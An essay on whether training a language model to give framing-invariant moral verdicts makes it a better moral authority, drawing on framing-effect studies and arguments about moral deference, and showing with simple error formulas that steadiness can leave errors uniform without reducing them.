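# Whether framing-invariant moral judgment makes an AI system a better moral authority

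## What framing invariance and moral authority mean

People's moral judgments can change with the wording of a case, even when the facts stay the same. A standard example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen, and pulling a lever would send it down a side track, where it would kill one person. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants life-and-death dilemmas in a "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas in a "save" wording. People agreed more readily to pull the lever when the choice was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one, although they knew in both cases that pulling it would save five people and kill one.

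Developers might train a language model, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots, to give the same verdict on both versions. Its judgments would then lack a fault that human judgments have, which could suggest that people should take its word on moral matters. The opposite view is that a model's verdicts can be steady but wrong, and that this training may only make its mistakes uniform. This disagreement depends on several ideas that people often confuse when they talk about "bias" and "consistency".

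### Framing effects and framing invariance

A framing effect is a change in a moral verdict caused by a difference in presentation that people consider morally irrelevant. The term goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that redescribing options can change people's choices even when the relevant information stays the same. Psychologists and economists often use the term only for effects of wording. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, follows the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in also applying it to the order in which cases are presented. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order affected answers in one series of dilemmas but had no major effect in two others.

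Their study does not quite fit the definition, because it asked people to resolve the dilemmas, and people can choose an action for practical as well as moral reasons. Demaree-Cotton leaves it out of her survey of the evidence for this reason. But some of the experiments she includes asked directly whether turning the trolley is morally acceptable, and those answers shifted too.

Demaree-Cotton explains why such a shift involves a mistake by looking at what a moral verdict commits a person to. Suppose a woman hears the "kill" version and judges that turning the trolley is wrong. She is then committed to the same verdict on the same story told in a Scottish accent, since an accent has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. If wording has no bearing on it either, she is also committed to the same verdict on the "save" version. But if she would have called the act right had she heard that version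 first, one of the two verdicts must be false. An onlooker can know this without settling whether turning the trolley is wrong.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a judge's verdict changes when only the framing changes. Most people in these experiments see only one version of a case, so researchers have to estimate from the difference between two groups how many would have answered differently under the other framing. With a model, anyone can present both versions in separate sessions and count the changed verdicts.

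A bias trigger is a feature of a question that tends to shift the verdict without bearing on its truth. The shift it causes is called the framing effect. The word "killing" in the trolley text is one trigger. Another is the asker's own opinion, as when she writes "I think he did nothing wrong" just before asking whether he did anything wrong. A sympathetic narrator can also be a trigger if she describes a quarrel in a way that makes the reader take her side.

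Framing invariance means giving the same verdict on a case under every presentation in a stated set. A judge who gives the same verdict whether a case is worded with "kill" or "save" may still change it when the cases appear in a different order, so calling a judge framing-invariant means very little without specifying the framings. Someone also has to decide which framings belong in the set.

### A judge who says "permissible" to everything

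Suppose that six of ten acts are permissible and four are wrong. A judge hears each case in two wordings, which makes twenty questions, and answers "permissible" every time. The flip rate is zero, so the judge is perfectly invariant over these wordings, but only twelve of the twenty answers are correct.

A second judge gets nine of the ten cases right under both wordings and answers the tenth correctly under only one. This judge has a flip rate of one in ten and gives nineteen correct answers out of twenty. Reliability is the tendency of a judge's verdicts to be correct, so the second judge is much more reliable than the first, even though it is less steady.

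The word "reliable" can mislead, because psychologists often call a test reliable when it gives the same result twice. Repeatability is a better name for that property, and the first judge has it fully. Reliability in the sense of correctness also comes in degrees. As Demaree-Cotton points out, few epistemologists think a belief needs a perfectly reliable source to be justified, since even eyesight is sometimes wrong.

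Coherence is how well a judge's verdicts fit with one another, whether or not they are true. It requires invariance and more. The judge who permits everything also does well on coherence, since no permission contradicts another. But suppose the same judge also ranks stealing as worse than lying, promise-breaking as worse than stealing, and lying as worse than promise-breaking. If the judge gives this circular ranking under every wording, the ranking is invariant but incoherent.

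The four wrong acts that the first judge permits are coherent errors, which are mistakes that a judge makes in the same way under every framing. A test that checks only for verdicts that change between framings cannot detect them.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

Moral testimony is another party's statement that something is right or wrong, which the hearer has not worked out for herself. For example, a friend might say, without giving a reason, that it is wrong to eat octopus. The hearer may ignore the remark, treat it as one consideration among others, or think the question through herself.

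A person defers morally when she adopts a verdict because someone else gave it, not because she sees the reasons for it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of Rahij and Sonja, who are thinking of going for a walk when Rahij notices rain. He can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she will believe him because she trusts him, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. She defers only in the first case. If Rahij proves untrustworthy, she has reason to doubt her belief only if she relied on his word. Landes and colleagues call the second way of learning inspiration, and they observe that it works even when the speaker is joking or has no idea what he is talking about. A moral adviser's error rate therefore matters most to people who defer to it, since even an adviser that is often wrong can prompt someone to think for herself.

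A moral authority is a source whose moral verdicts give others reason to defer to it. It need not have a right to command. Rahij is an authority about the rain in the same limited sense, though Landes and colleagues concede that his authority is "not particularly impressive".

Optimists hold that moral deference is in principle as acceptable as deference about anything else. People take a historian's word that Constantine XI was the last emperor of Byzantium, and a physicist's word that the sky is blue because of how the atmosphere scatters light. Optimists think people can likewise take a good moral judge's word that a certain kind of lie is wrong. An optimist may still defer to hardly anyone in practice, thinking that good moral judges are very hard to recognise.

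Pessimists think there is something wrong with moral deference, at least when a morally mature adult does it rather than a child. They disagree about what is wrong with it. Landes and colleagues, who share much of the worry, mention the loss of understanding and of moral skill. Neither objection requires the source to be mistaken, so a pessimist can object to deferring even to a judge with a perfect record.

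### The hope for an unbiased adviser

If ordinary people's verdicts shift with framing, asking an expert may not help. In the scenarios Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used, even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects. They had earlier found that professional philosophers were no less subject to order effects than other people.

Philosophers described a judge without such faults long before anyone proposed building one. Roderick Firth gave the best-known description in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). His ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture and use them all at once. It is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being.

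Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that theories like Firth's are accounts of what rightness is. Firth did not mean his as a plan for an adviser. On these theories, an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it, and the approval is what makes it right. An ideal observer therefore cannot be wrong about what is right, whereas any actual judge can. Kawall also stresses that the theory is not a decision procedure. People need not imagine themselves omniscient; they can use whatever methods work, including talking with others who may notice a prejudice that they themselves miss.

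Still, the theory bears on advice. Kawall quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who lists among its merits that it explains why people facing a moral decision value the advice of "knowledgeable, impartial, and consistent persons". Brandt says it also explains why people give up earlier opinions that they think reflect self-interest, inconsistency or lack of information. He treats consistency as a credential alongside knowledge and impartiality, but does not offer it as a substitute for them.

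An old objection to Firth is that no human being fits his description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, accept the objection and suggest that software might come closer. They argue that people fall short of their own moral standards because they lack information, because intuition and emotion distort their judgment, or because their will is weak. In one of their examples, military quarantines were enforced against plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s but not against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death.

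Their advisor would start from the user's own values. A user might tell the software that she cares about animal welfare, or answer questions from which it infers her principles. The software then gathers the relevant facts and recommends, for example, a restaurant. Every recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". The user defers to the software on the facts and on what follows from her principles, but the principles remain hers. If the advice strikes her as absurd, she may revise her principles, which Giubilini and Savulescu count as a benefit of the advisor. They would also have moral experts install "moral filters", which might, for instance, stop the software from advising on killing or stealing. An advisor with that filter would presumably decline the trolley question.

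Giubilini and Savulescu call their advisor consistent, meaning that it will produce the same output when it is given the same moral criteria, would select the same facts as relevant, and is asked for the same type of advice. This is a weaker property than framing invariance. Software could satisfy the definition and still change its verdict between the two trolley texts if the word "killing" caused it to select different facts as relevant.

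Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) proposes using AI to reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgment, with kidney transplant allocation as the test case. Landes and colleagues think that language models have renewed interest in artificial moral advisors, but they want such systems to question users rather than act as authorities. A chatbot that simply answers "yes, that was wrong" gives a verdict even though nobody has supplied it with moral criteria. A user who accepts that verdict on the chatbot's word relies on it for more than Giubilini and Savulescu's user relies on their advisor.

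### From invariance to authority

The case for extending that trust to a framing-invariant model can be put in five steps:

1. Framing makes human moral verdicts err.
2. Developers can make a model framing-invariant.
3. A framing-invariant judge errs less.
4. People have reason to defer to a judge who errs less.
5. So people have reason to defer to the framing-invariant model.

Sinnott-Armstrong anticipated the first premise in an argument that Demaree-Cotton sets out and disputes. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions are subject to framing effects and unreliable in many circumstances. Since people ought to know this, he concludes, their intuitions in those circumstances are justified only if they can be inferred from other things they believe. On this view, a person who doubts an intuition would look for support in her own beliefs. The five-step argument needs further premises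 because it concludes that she should turn to a different judge.

In the third and fourth premises, "errs less" has to mean "makes fewer moral mistakes overall than the people who would defer". Making fewer framing mistakes would not be enough, because the fourth premise concerns a judge's whole record on the questions at hand. That premise is also the one a pessimist about moral deference will want to reject or restrict. The conclusion is only that there is a reason to defer, which other reasons may outweigh.

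On the rival reading, invariance only makes a model's errors consistent. Someone who takes this view can accept that framing leads people astray, that developers can train the effect out of a model, and that people have reason to defer to whoever errs less, but denies that removing the effect makes the model err less. Suppose that turning the trolley is right, and that a model calls it right in the "save" wording and wrong in the "kill" wording. If developers train the model to answer both versions alike, its flip rate drops to zero whichever answer it settles on, but settling on "right" removes an error, while settling on "wrong" adds one.

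## How far framing sways people, and what removing it would gain

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against moral intuitions depends on the premise that a person's intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where framing affects them. Demaree-Cotton agrees that a verdict that changes with the framing involves a mistake, but she rejects the premise because it doesn't account for how often framing changes people's verdicts. If rewording a case changed only one verdict in a thousand, framing would affect moral intuitions, but hardly anyone would stop trusting them.

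She replaces it with the weaker premise that intuitions are unreliable if framing is sufficiently likely to determine them. A frame determines a person's belief if they would have formed a contrary belief had only the frame changed. Sinnott-Armstrong then needs a figure to show that framing determines a large share of intuitions. He doesn't set an exact limit on acceptable error, but he suggests that a belief is unjustified if the believer can reasonably put its probability of error as high as 0.45.

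### Reading a flip rate off two groups

Demaree-Cotton uses the gap between the two groups in a framing experiment to measure how often the framing determines a verdict. Her worked example comes from an experiment that Haidt and Baron published in 1996. Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it, and he knows that a third of the cars from that year break down at 50,000. When Kathy asks which year's cars had the defect, he says 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral Nick's lie was on a hundred-point scale three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half of them began with the stranger and half with the friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend.

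From the 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton infers that a participant picked at random had a 78% chance of giving the same verdict if the cases had come in the other order. She applies this method to every study of moral framing she knew of that reported usable figures. Across thirty statistically significant effects, the share of people who would have kept their verdict ranges from 60% to 96% and averages about 80%. That average is well above the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong treats as clearly too low, and Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think it high enough to justify an intuition until contrary evidence turns up.

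In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) points out that Demaree-Cotton words her conclusion as if intuitions were about 80% reliable, when the figure measures only their repeatability.

Demaree-Cotton suspects that everyday moral judgment is steadier than her average suggests. Psychologists choose difficult dilemmas that are far from ordinary life, so participants probably hold weak views on them. Outside morality, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, though she concedes that researchers had not yet confirmed this for moral questions. The effects also vary among trolley cases. In the studies she surveys, the order in which cases are presented shifts verdicts on pulling the lever but makes no significant difference to verdicts on the footbridge case, where the only way to save five people is to push a very large man into the trolley's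 path.

Demaree-Cotton also considers two worries about her 20% figure. The first is that outside the laboratory, loaded wording, an unlucky order of presentation and a sympathetic narrator may all influence a person at once. If each independently determined a fifth of the person's verdicts, together they would determine almost half. She answers that nobody had yet studied how several framings combine, so their effects may not add up like this. The second worry is that an average of 20% could describe a population in which one person in five follows the framing every time and the rest never do. She guesses that the truth lies between this and everyone being swayed equally often. But if some people are much steadier than others, the steady ones have little to gain from an adviser whose main merit is steadiness.

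### What the gap between groups leaves out

The 22% in the car experiment is only a minimum, because people swayed in opposite directions cancel each other out. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 would call the lie to a friend worse only if they started with the stranger, and another 8 only if they started with the friend. The two groups would still differ by 22 points, but the verdicts of 38 people in every 100 would depend on the order.

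The percentages are consistent with any flip rate from 22% to 46%. Only 12% of the stranger-first group failed to rate the lie to a friend as worse, so at most 12 people in 100 could have flipped against the usual direction, in which case 34 would have flipped with it. Demaree-Cotton gets the lowest figure because she assumes that nobody flips against the usual direction. That assumption is natural for a word like "killing", which presumably pushes most people the same way, but less safe for the order of the cases, which could lead one person to match their earlier answer and another to draw a contrast with it.

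Demaree-Cotton's table includes a case in which two groups shifted in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save several others, and they made the agent either "you" or a man called Jim. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is merely one of framing. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said yes about "you" and 53% about Jim. Among philosophers, 36% said yes about "you" and 9% about Jim. An experimenter who pooled equal numbers of the two groups would have found about 28% for "you" and 31% for Jim, and might have concluded that the change of agent made no difference, even though at least a quarter of each group would have changed their verdict.

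McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, make a similar objection to Demaree-Cotton's method. They argue that a difference between groups obscures how susceptibility to framing varies across people and types of intuition, and that it does not equal the chance that a frame determined a random person's verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument Demaree-Cotton attacked, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly his reply to her.

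The obvious remedy is a within-subject design, in which the same person judges both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing this way in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of how far framing affects moral judgment, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This conclusion is narrower than Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier one, which was about moral intuitions in general.

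In within-subject studies, the first answer can influence the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave each participant one disaster story worded in terms of people who would "be saved" and another worded in terms of people who would "die". Choices in the second story moved towards those that people usually make under the first story's wording. So someone who has just answered the "saved" version reacts less strongly to the "die" version than if she had seen it alone. Counting her changes of verdict could understate how much the wording matters to people who hear only one version.

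In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, 1,313 participants rated both cases in each of five morally equivalent pairs on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. That figure includes changes that leave the verdict the same, such as a move from 5 to 6, so it is not the rate at which people reversed their verdicts. The average difference was about one point per pair, and some one-point differences would probably appear even if people rated an identical text twice.

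When the participants then had a chance to answer again, they fully removed 46% of their inconsistencies, reduced about 17%, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse. People who saw the two cases together on one screen reduced their overall inconsistency by 38% on average, compared with 23% for people who saw them separately again. Some participants also saw their own earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. They reduced their inconsistency by 48%, but the further improvement was not statistically significant. Some people acknowledged an inconsistency but kept it, while others removed one without acknowledging it.

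A person who worries about framing can compare the two versions side by side and answer again, instead of relying on her first reaction or deferring to someone else's verdict. These results show that doing so removes a good share of the inconsistency in a few minutes, though it does not guarantee that she will keep the better of her two answers.

### Wording effects across the published studies

Nearly all the entries in Demaree-Cotton's table concern order, and the rest concern changes in who the agent is. McDonald and colleagues instead looked at valence framing, which describes the same options by their good outcomes or by their bad ones. The model for these experiments is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three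 chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programme as one in which 400 people will die, 22% chose it.

McDonald and colleagues gathered 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. In the studies that compared different groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call moderate. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones. Correcting for it reduced the effect to 0.22, which is small but still statistically significant.

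A rough conversion makes these figures comparable with Demaree-Cotton's. If people's leanings follow a bell curve and the line between "yes" and "no" falls midway between the two groups' averages, an effect of 0.50 produces a gap of about 20 percentage points in the share who say yes, and an effect of 0.22 produces a gap of about 9. The uncorrected average is therefore close to Demaree-Cotton's, although the framings are different. Her average would probably shrink too if she allowed for publication bias, since she draws on published studies and leaves out non-significant effects. McDonald and colleagues say their analysis shows that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. The corrected figure does not obviously support them, unless many people switch their answers in opposite directions and cancel each other out in the average.

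An effect remains after the correction. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing continues to look solid, while research on priming, which seemed to show that cues people barely notice can sway their judgments, has had spectacular replication failures. An argument about framing should therefore rest on experiments that change wording or order, not on priming experiments with smells or cleaning products.

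### Whether training and reflection help

Framing swayed philosophers about as much as other academics in a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. In their version of the disease problem, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. When the first story they saw used the word "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it used "saved". The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%, so the philosophers' gap was slightly larger, though not significantly so.

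The order of the cases also affected participants' ratings. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar, the study's version of the lever case, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 3.2 among people who judged this case first, but 4.2, on the bad side of neutral, among people who had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a man into the boxcar's path. Ratings of the pushing case shifted less, from 5.5 to 5.2, but footbridge-type cases are still not quite as immune to order as Demaree-Cotton's survey suggested.

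Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects of order and wording. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different descriptions of the case, then imposed a fifteen-second delay before the question appeared. The median time spent on the first boxcar case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. Participants who received the instruction were less likely to give both boxcar cases the same rating, but their answers depended no less on order or wording.

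Expertise on these problems did not help either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the diversion case came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it does not show that studying ethics makes people more susceptible. However, a minute and a half of thought is a modest test of reflection, and *Fallible but improvable* gives some reason to think that people do better when they see both versions than when they are told to imagine the one they have not seen.

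### Strength of conviction

So far, framing has mostly been measured by whether it changes a verdict. Andow argues that this misses part of the problem, because framing can also change how strongly a person holds the same verdict. In a small study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, participants judged whether a man should open a trapdoor to stop a trolley. Their average answer on a six-point scale was 3.24 when the cases came in one order and 2.12 when they came in the other. Both averages fall on the same side of the midpoint, 3.5, but the first is close to indifference and the second is fairly firm. Andow calculates that order shifted answers by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations in the four cases it affected, which is large by the usual conventions. But each order had only 25 participants, which makes these the figures Demaree-Cotton trusts least.

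Andow uses two people with the same intuitions to explain why strength matters. John feels strongly that it is wrong to claim benefits to which one has no legal right, and feels weakly that the state should support people with certain disabilities. Jane has the same intuitions with the strengths reversed. They would answer every yes-or-no question alike, but would probably design different benefit systems. If the order of two seminars could change the strengths of someone's intuitions from John's to Jane's, counting changed verdicts would not reveal it. Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid this problem by using only the direction of their intuitions, but he doubts that they can fully do so, since much of the weighing happens without their noticing.

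The same gap can occur in an AI adviser. A model may answer "permissible" under every wording while its confidence varies with the wording from almost certain to nearly undecided. A user who asks it to weigh two considerations against each other would notice the difference.

### How much error framing causes

No experiment on these dilemmas comes with an agreed list of correct answers, so none of them can measure how often people are wrong. A flip rate does set a minimum, however. Take a person who judges yes-or-no cases and meets each case in one of two equally likely framings. Let d be her flip rate. When she flips on a case, one of her two answers is wrong, so over many such cases she is wrong half the time. On all other cases she gives the same answer under both framings. Let e be the share of these steady cases on which that answer is wrong. Her overall error rate is then

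error = d/2 + (1 − d)e

If a person's judgment flips with the framing in 20% of cases (d = 0.2) and is wrong in 25% of the rest (e = 0.25), then of every 100 cases she flips on 20 and gets 10 of those wrong, and she is steady on 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. Her error rate is 30%, and two thirds of her mistakes are coherent errors unrelated to the framing. The value of d is Demaree-Cotton's average read as a flip rate. It is only a convenient round number, since publication bias inflates the measured gap and flips in opposite directions shrink it by cancelling out. The value of e is invented.

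In her dispute with Sinnott-Armstrong, Demaree-Cotton compares the 80% of people who would have kept their verdict with his example of a belief that is only 55% likely to be right. But a person whose verdict depends on the frame still has an even chance of being right, so under the formula a flip rate of 20% adds only 10 points of error. For framing alone to bring the error rate up to 45%, people would have to flip on 90% of cases. In that respect her argument is stronger than she makes it. But a low flip rate guarantees little. With d at 0.2, the total error could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on e, which no framing experiment can measure. Andow makes the related observation that framing effects by themselves could never show intuitions to be less than 50% reliable.

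Now suppose that the person, or whoever builds a model to replace her, removes every flip by settling each of the 20 unstable cases on a single answer. Let q be the share of those cases that end up with the right answer. The error rate becomes d(1 − q) + (1 − d)e. The steady cases contribute the same amount as before, so they drop out of the comparison, and the gain is

gain = d(q − 1/2)

| Share of unstable cases settled correctly (q) | Error rate before | Error rate after |
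|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 36% |

The flip rate falls from 20% to zero in every row. The largest possible gain is 10 points, if the 20 cases that had flipped all come out right, and the largest possible loss is also 10. The 20 coherent errors remain in all three rows.

The flip rate does not determine q. In the trolley case, a rule that always keeps the answer people give to the "save" wording will do well if the word "killing" misleads them, but badly if talk of saving people distracts them from the one who dies. Anyone claiming an improvement therefore needs separate evidence about which wording misleads people.

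The one-half in the formula comes from assuming that the two framings are equally common. If a person usually hears cases in the wording that leads her to the right answer, she might already judge 70% of the unstable cases correctly, and settling them would then help only if q is above 0.7. A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of both wordings could therefore overestimate how much the model helps people who mostly hear the better one.

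### Comparing the person with a steady model

A model that never flips has no framing errors, so its error rate is the share of cases it gets wrong under every wording. If that share is 35%, the model does worse than this person, who is wrong 30% of the time. Over 100 cases, each asked in both wordings, she would give 60 wrong answers out of 200 and the model would give 70. If she adopted all of its verdicts, her answers would no longer change with the wording, but she would get 10 more of them wrong.

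A steady model with an error rate of 28% would beat her overall. If its mistakes are spread evenly, though, it would do worse than she does on the cases where she is steady, because she is wrong on only 25% of those. Deferring to it on everything would lower her error rate to 28%, and deferring only where she flips would lower it further, to about 26%.

By the same reasoning, the 35% model could help her if she consulted it only on the 20 unstable cases. If its mistakes were again spread evenly, she would get 7 of them wrong instead of 10, and her total error would fall from 30% to 27%. She could identify the unstable cases by looking at both wordings. But the model would also have to do better than a coin toss on these cases, which she finds hard. If they are hard for everyone, its average record is a poor guide to how it will do on them.

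### Verdicts that come in degrees

A judge who says how wrong an act is, and not just whether it is wrong, can miss by a little or a lot. Suppose that every act has a correct rating on a hundred-point scale of wrongness. This is a large assumption, but it allows for changes of the kind that Andow describes. A person's bias is her average error over the framings she meets, counting ratings that are too high as positive and ratings that are too low as negative. Her spread is the standard deviation of her ratings across those framings, and the variance is the spread squared. These quantities are related by a standard formula:

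mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error equals b + u, where b is the bias and u is how far that framing moves her from her own average. Its square is b² + 2bu + u². Over all the framings u averages zero, so the middle term disappears and the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose the person rates an act 30 points too high under one wording and 10 points too low under the other. Her bias is 10 and her spread is 20, so her mean squared error is 100 + 400, or 500. A model that rates the act 25 points too high under both wordings has no spread, but its mean squared error is 625. Squaring penalises large misses heavily, but the person is also more accurate without it, since she is off by 20 points on average and the model by 25.

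A steady model would need a bias below about 22 points, the square root of 500, to beat her. She could also improve without a model by averaging her ratings under the two wordings. She would then be 10 points too high each time, and her mean squared error would drop from 500 to 100. Averaging removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, so it cannot increase her mean squared error. Using one of her original ratings for both wordings could increase it, to 900 if she kept the higher one. Yes-or-no verdicts have no midpoint, so whoever removes the flips has to choose one of the two verdicts.

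## Which differences in description should not change a moral verdict

Before training a model to stop changing its verdicts when a case is reworded, a developer has to decide which descriptions should receive the same verdict. This is easy for the "kill" and "save" versions of the trolley case and harder for other pairs. If the developer pairs two cases that deserve different verdicts, training will make the model more consistent but less accurate.

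### Invariance under a set of changes

Let x be a case as a judge meets it, including anything she has just read, and let f(x) be her verdict. A change g turns one case into another. It might replace "save" with "kill", or put a footbridge case in front of the lever case. If G is a set of such changes, the judge is invariant under G when

f(x) = f(g(x)) for every case x and every change g in G

Small changes add up under this definition. If g and h both belong to G, then f(h(g(x))) = f(g(x)) = f(x), because g(x) is itself a case. The judge must therefore ignore the two changes together. For example, a developer might rewrite "pushes the man off the bridge" as "makes the man fall off the bridge", then as "opens a trapdoor under the man", then as "sends the trolley towards the man". Each step looks minor, but putting all of them in G requires the same verdict on pushing the man as on pulling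 the lever, and many people judge those two acts differently.

Each change a developer adds to G makes the condition harder to meet. If G contained every possible change, only a judge who gave the same verdict on everything, such as "permissible", could meet the condition.

Now write t(x) for the correct verdict. A change belongs in G only if t(x) = t(g(x)) in every case. Suppose a developer includes a change that alters the correct yes-or-no verdict in 30% of cases. An invariant judge answers alike before and after the change, so in each of those pairs she gets exactly one of the two answers wrong. At least 15% of her answers are therefore wrong. In general, if the correct verdict differs in a share r of the pairs, then

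error of an invariant judge ≥ r/2

A flip guarantees a mistake where the correct verdict stays the same, and steadiness guarantees one where it changes.

Choosing G requires moral knowledge, as Demaree-Cotton acknowledges when she notes that the idea of a frame rests on assumptions about what is morally relevant. But it doesn't require knowing the correct verdict in every case, since a person can recognize that a narrator's accent is morally irrelevant without having a view on the trolley problem.

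### From typefaces to victims

Nobody thinks the typeface of a trolley case affects what the person at the lever should do. But the definition covers every case, and an accent matters in some of them. If the question is whether a comedian insulted his Scottish neighbours by imitating them, the accent he put on is part of what he did. The developer would have to change only the narrator's accent and leave the comedian's as it is.

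It is less clear whether the agent's identity should change the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is morally irrelevant, and researchers who count a model's change of verdict between the first and the third person as a flip take his side. Demaree-Cotton disagrees. A reader who learns that "Jim" has to decide whether to shoot someone knows almost nothing about Jim. If the text uses "you" instead, she can draw on her knowledge of her own attitudes, emotions and abilities. She may reasonably conclude that she would act from different motives than a stranger would, suffer more afterwards, or fail to carry out the act. These differences can affect what she ought to do, so she can judge Jim and herself differently without making a mistake.

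It is hard to tell how much of the measured shift this explains. In an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz that Demaree-Cotton includes in her table, 65% of participants thought it permissible for "you" to turn the trolley, and 90% thought it permissible for "John". Pulling a lever takes no special ability, so the participants' inferences would have to concern motives or the aftermath. In the experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, the same kind of change shifted the judgments of philosophers and other people in opposite directions, which is hard to account for with any single explanation. Experimenters could describe John in as much detail as readers know about themselves. If the gap remained, missing information would not be the cause. A language model may also interpret "you" as either an AI system or a human character in the story, which complicates the comparison.

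Fundraisers often show one named child instead of a figure for all the children in need. The name by itself gives that child no stronger claim to help, but switching from an identified victim to a statistical one can also change who bears the risk. The expected number of deaths is one whether a known person will certainly die or 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Someone who cares only about that number will treat the two cases alike, but someone who thinks an act must be justifiable to each person it affects may give priority to the known person, whose complaint is much stronger than that of anyone facing a tiny risk. So a developer can safely include adding a name in G, but not concentrating risk on one person.

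### Differences that moral theories dispute

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so for them it makes no difference in itself whether a doctor causes a death or fails to prevent one. Many other moral theories treat causing a death as worse. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a death as a side effect of saving others can be permissible even where causing it as a means would be wrong. The man's death is a side effect in the lever case, but in the footbridge case his body is used to stop the trolley.

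The footbridge case also involves what psychologists call personal force, meaning that the agent's muscles act directly on the victim. Dropping the man through a trapdoor removes the personal force but still uses him as a means. If a judge condemns the push and allows the trapdoor, a defender of double effect should call that a flip, because the doctrine doesn't consider personal force. A consequentialist would also call it a flip, but the two would disagree about a judge who condemns the trapdoor and allows the lever.

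A developer cannot settle this disagreement just by polling people, because the order in which people judge scenarios also affects their views of the distinctions. Demaree-Cotton includes figures from an earlier experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Among those who had judged the side-effect scenarios first, 62% said yes, compared with 46% of those who had judged the means scenarios first. In a dilemma about a life vest, 38% of the philosophers with a doctorate in ethics rated the act and the omission as equally good or bad when the act came first, compared with 17% when the omission came first. If a developer used such a poll to choose G, the standard for detecting order effects would itself depend on the order of the poll's scenarios.

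### When it may be reasonable to respond to wording

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie dispute an assumption behind most of the discussion so far, that wording is irrelevant as long as the facts stay the same. A speaker's choice of words can convey facts that the words don't state. In one of their experiments, participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one. When the experimenter then asked for the "half-empty" glass, they tended to pick the one that had been full. Both glasses now held the same amount, but "half-empty" suggested that the level had fallen.

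The same thing happens in moral descriptions. Suppose that 40 of a factory's 100 workers keep their jobs after a reorganisation, and the manager can say either that she "saved 40 jobs" or that she "cut 60". If she says "saved", a listener may infer that the factory was about to close, which would make the cuts easier to justify. Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference:

odds after hearing "saved" = odds before × P("saved" if closing) / P("saved" if not closing)

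If managers of closing factories say "saved" 90% of the time and other managers say it 30% of the time, hearing the word should triple a listener's odds that the factory was closing. A listener who thought closure 50% likely should now think it 75% likely. A model that has learned to ignore the difference between "saved" and "cut" would lose this information.

The best reply to Sher and McKenzie is that a listener who infers different facts is judging a different case. Their argument explains why some apparent framing effects involve no mistake, but it doesn't justify changing a verdict when one's beliefs about the facts stay the same. If an experimenter picks the wording at random, both probabilities in the formula are equal and the wording gives no information about the case. The trolley participants also knew how many people would live and die under either wording. A person describing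 her own quarrel is likely to choose flattering words whether or not she behaved well, so a listener can learn little from her choice. Where wording does give information, an adviser can state the inference as a condition, for example by saying that the cuts were justified if the factory was about to close, and that verdict can stay the same under both wordings.

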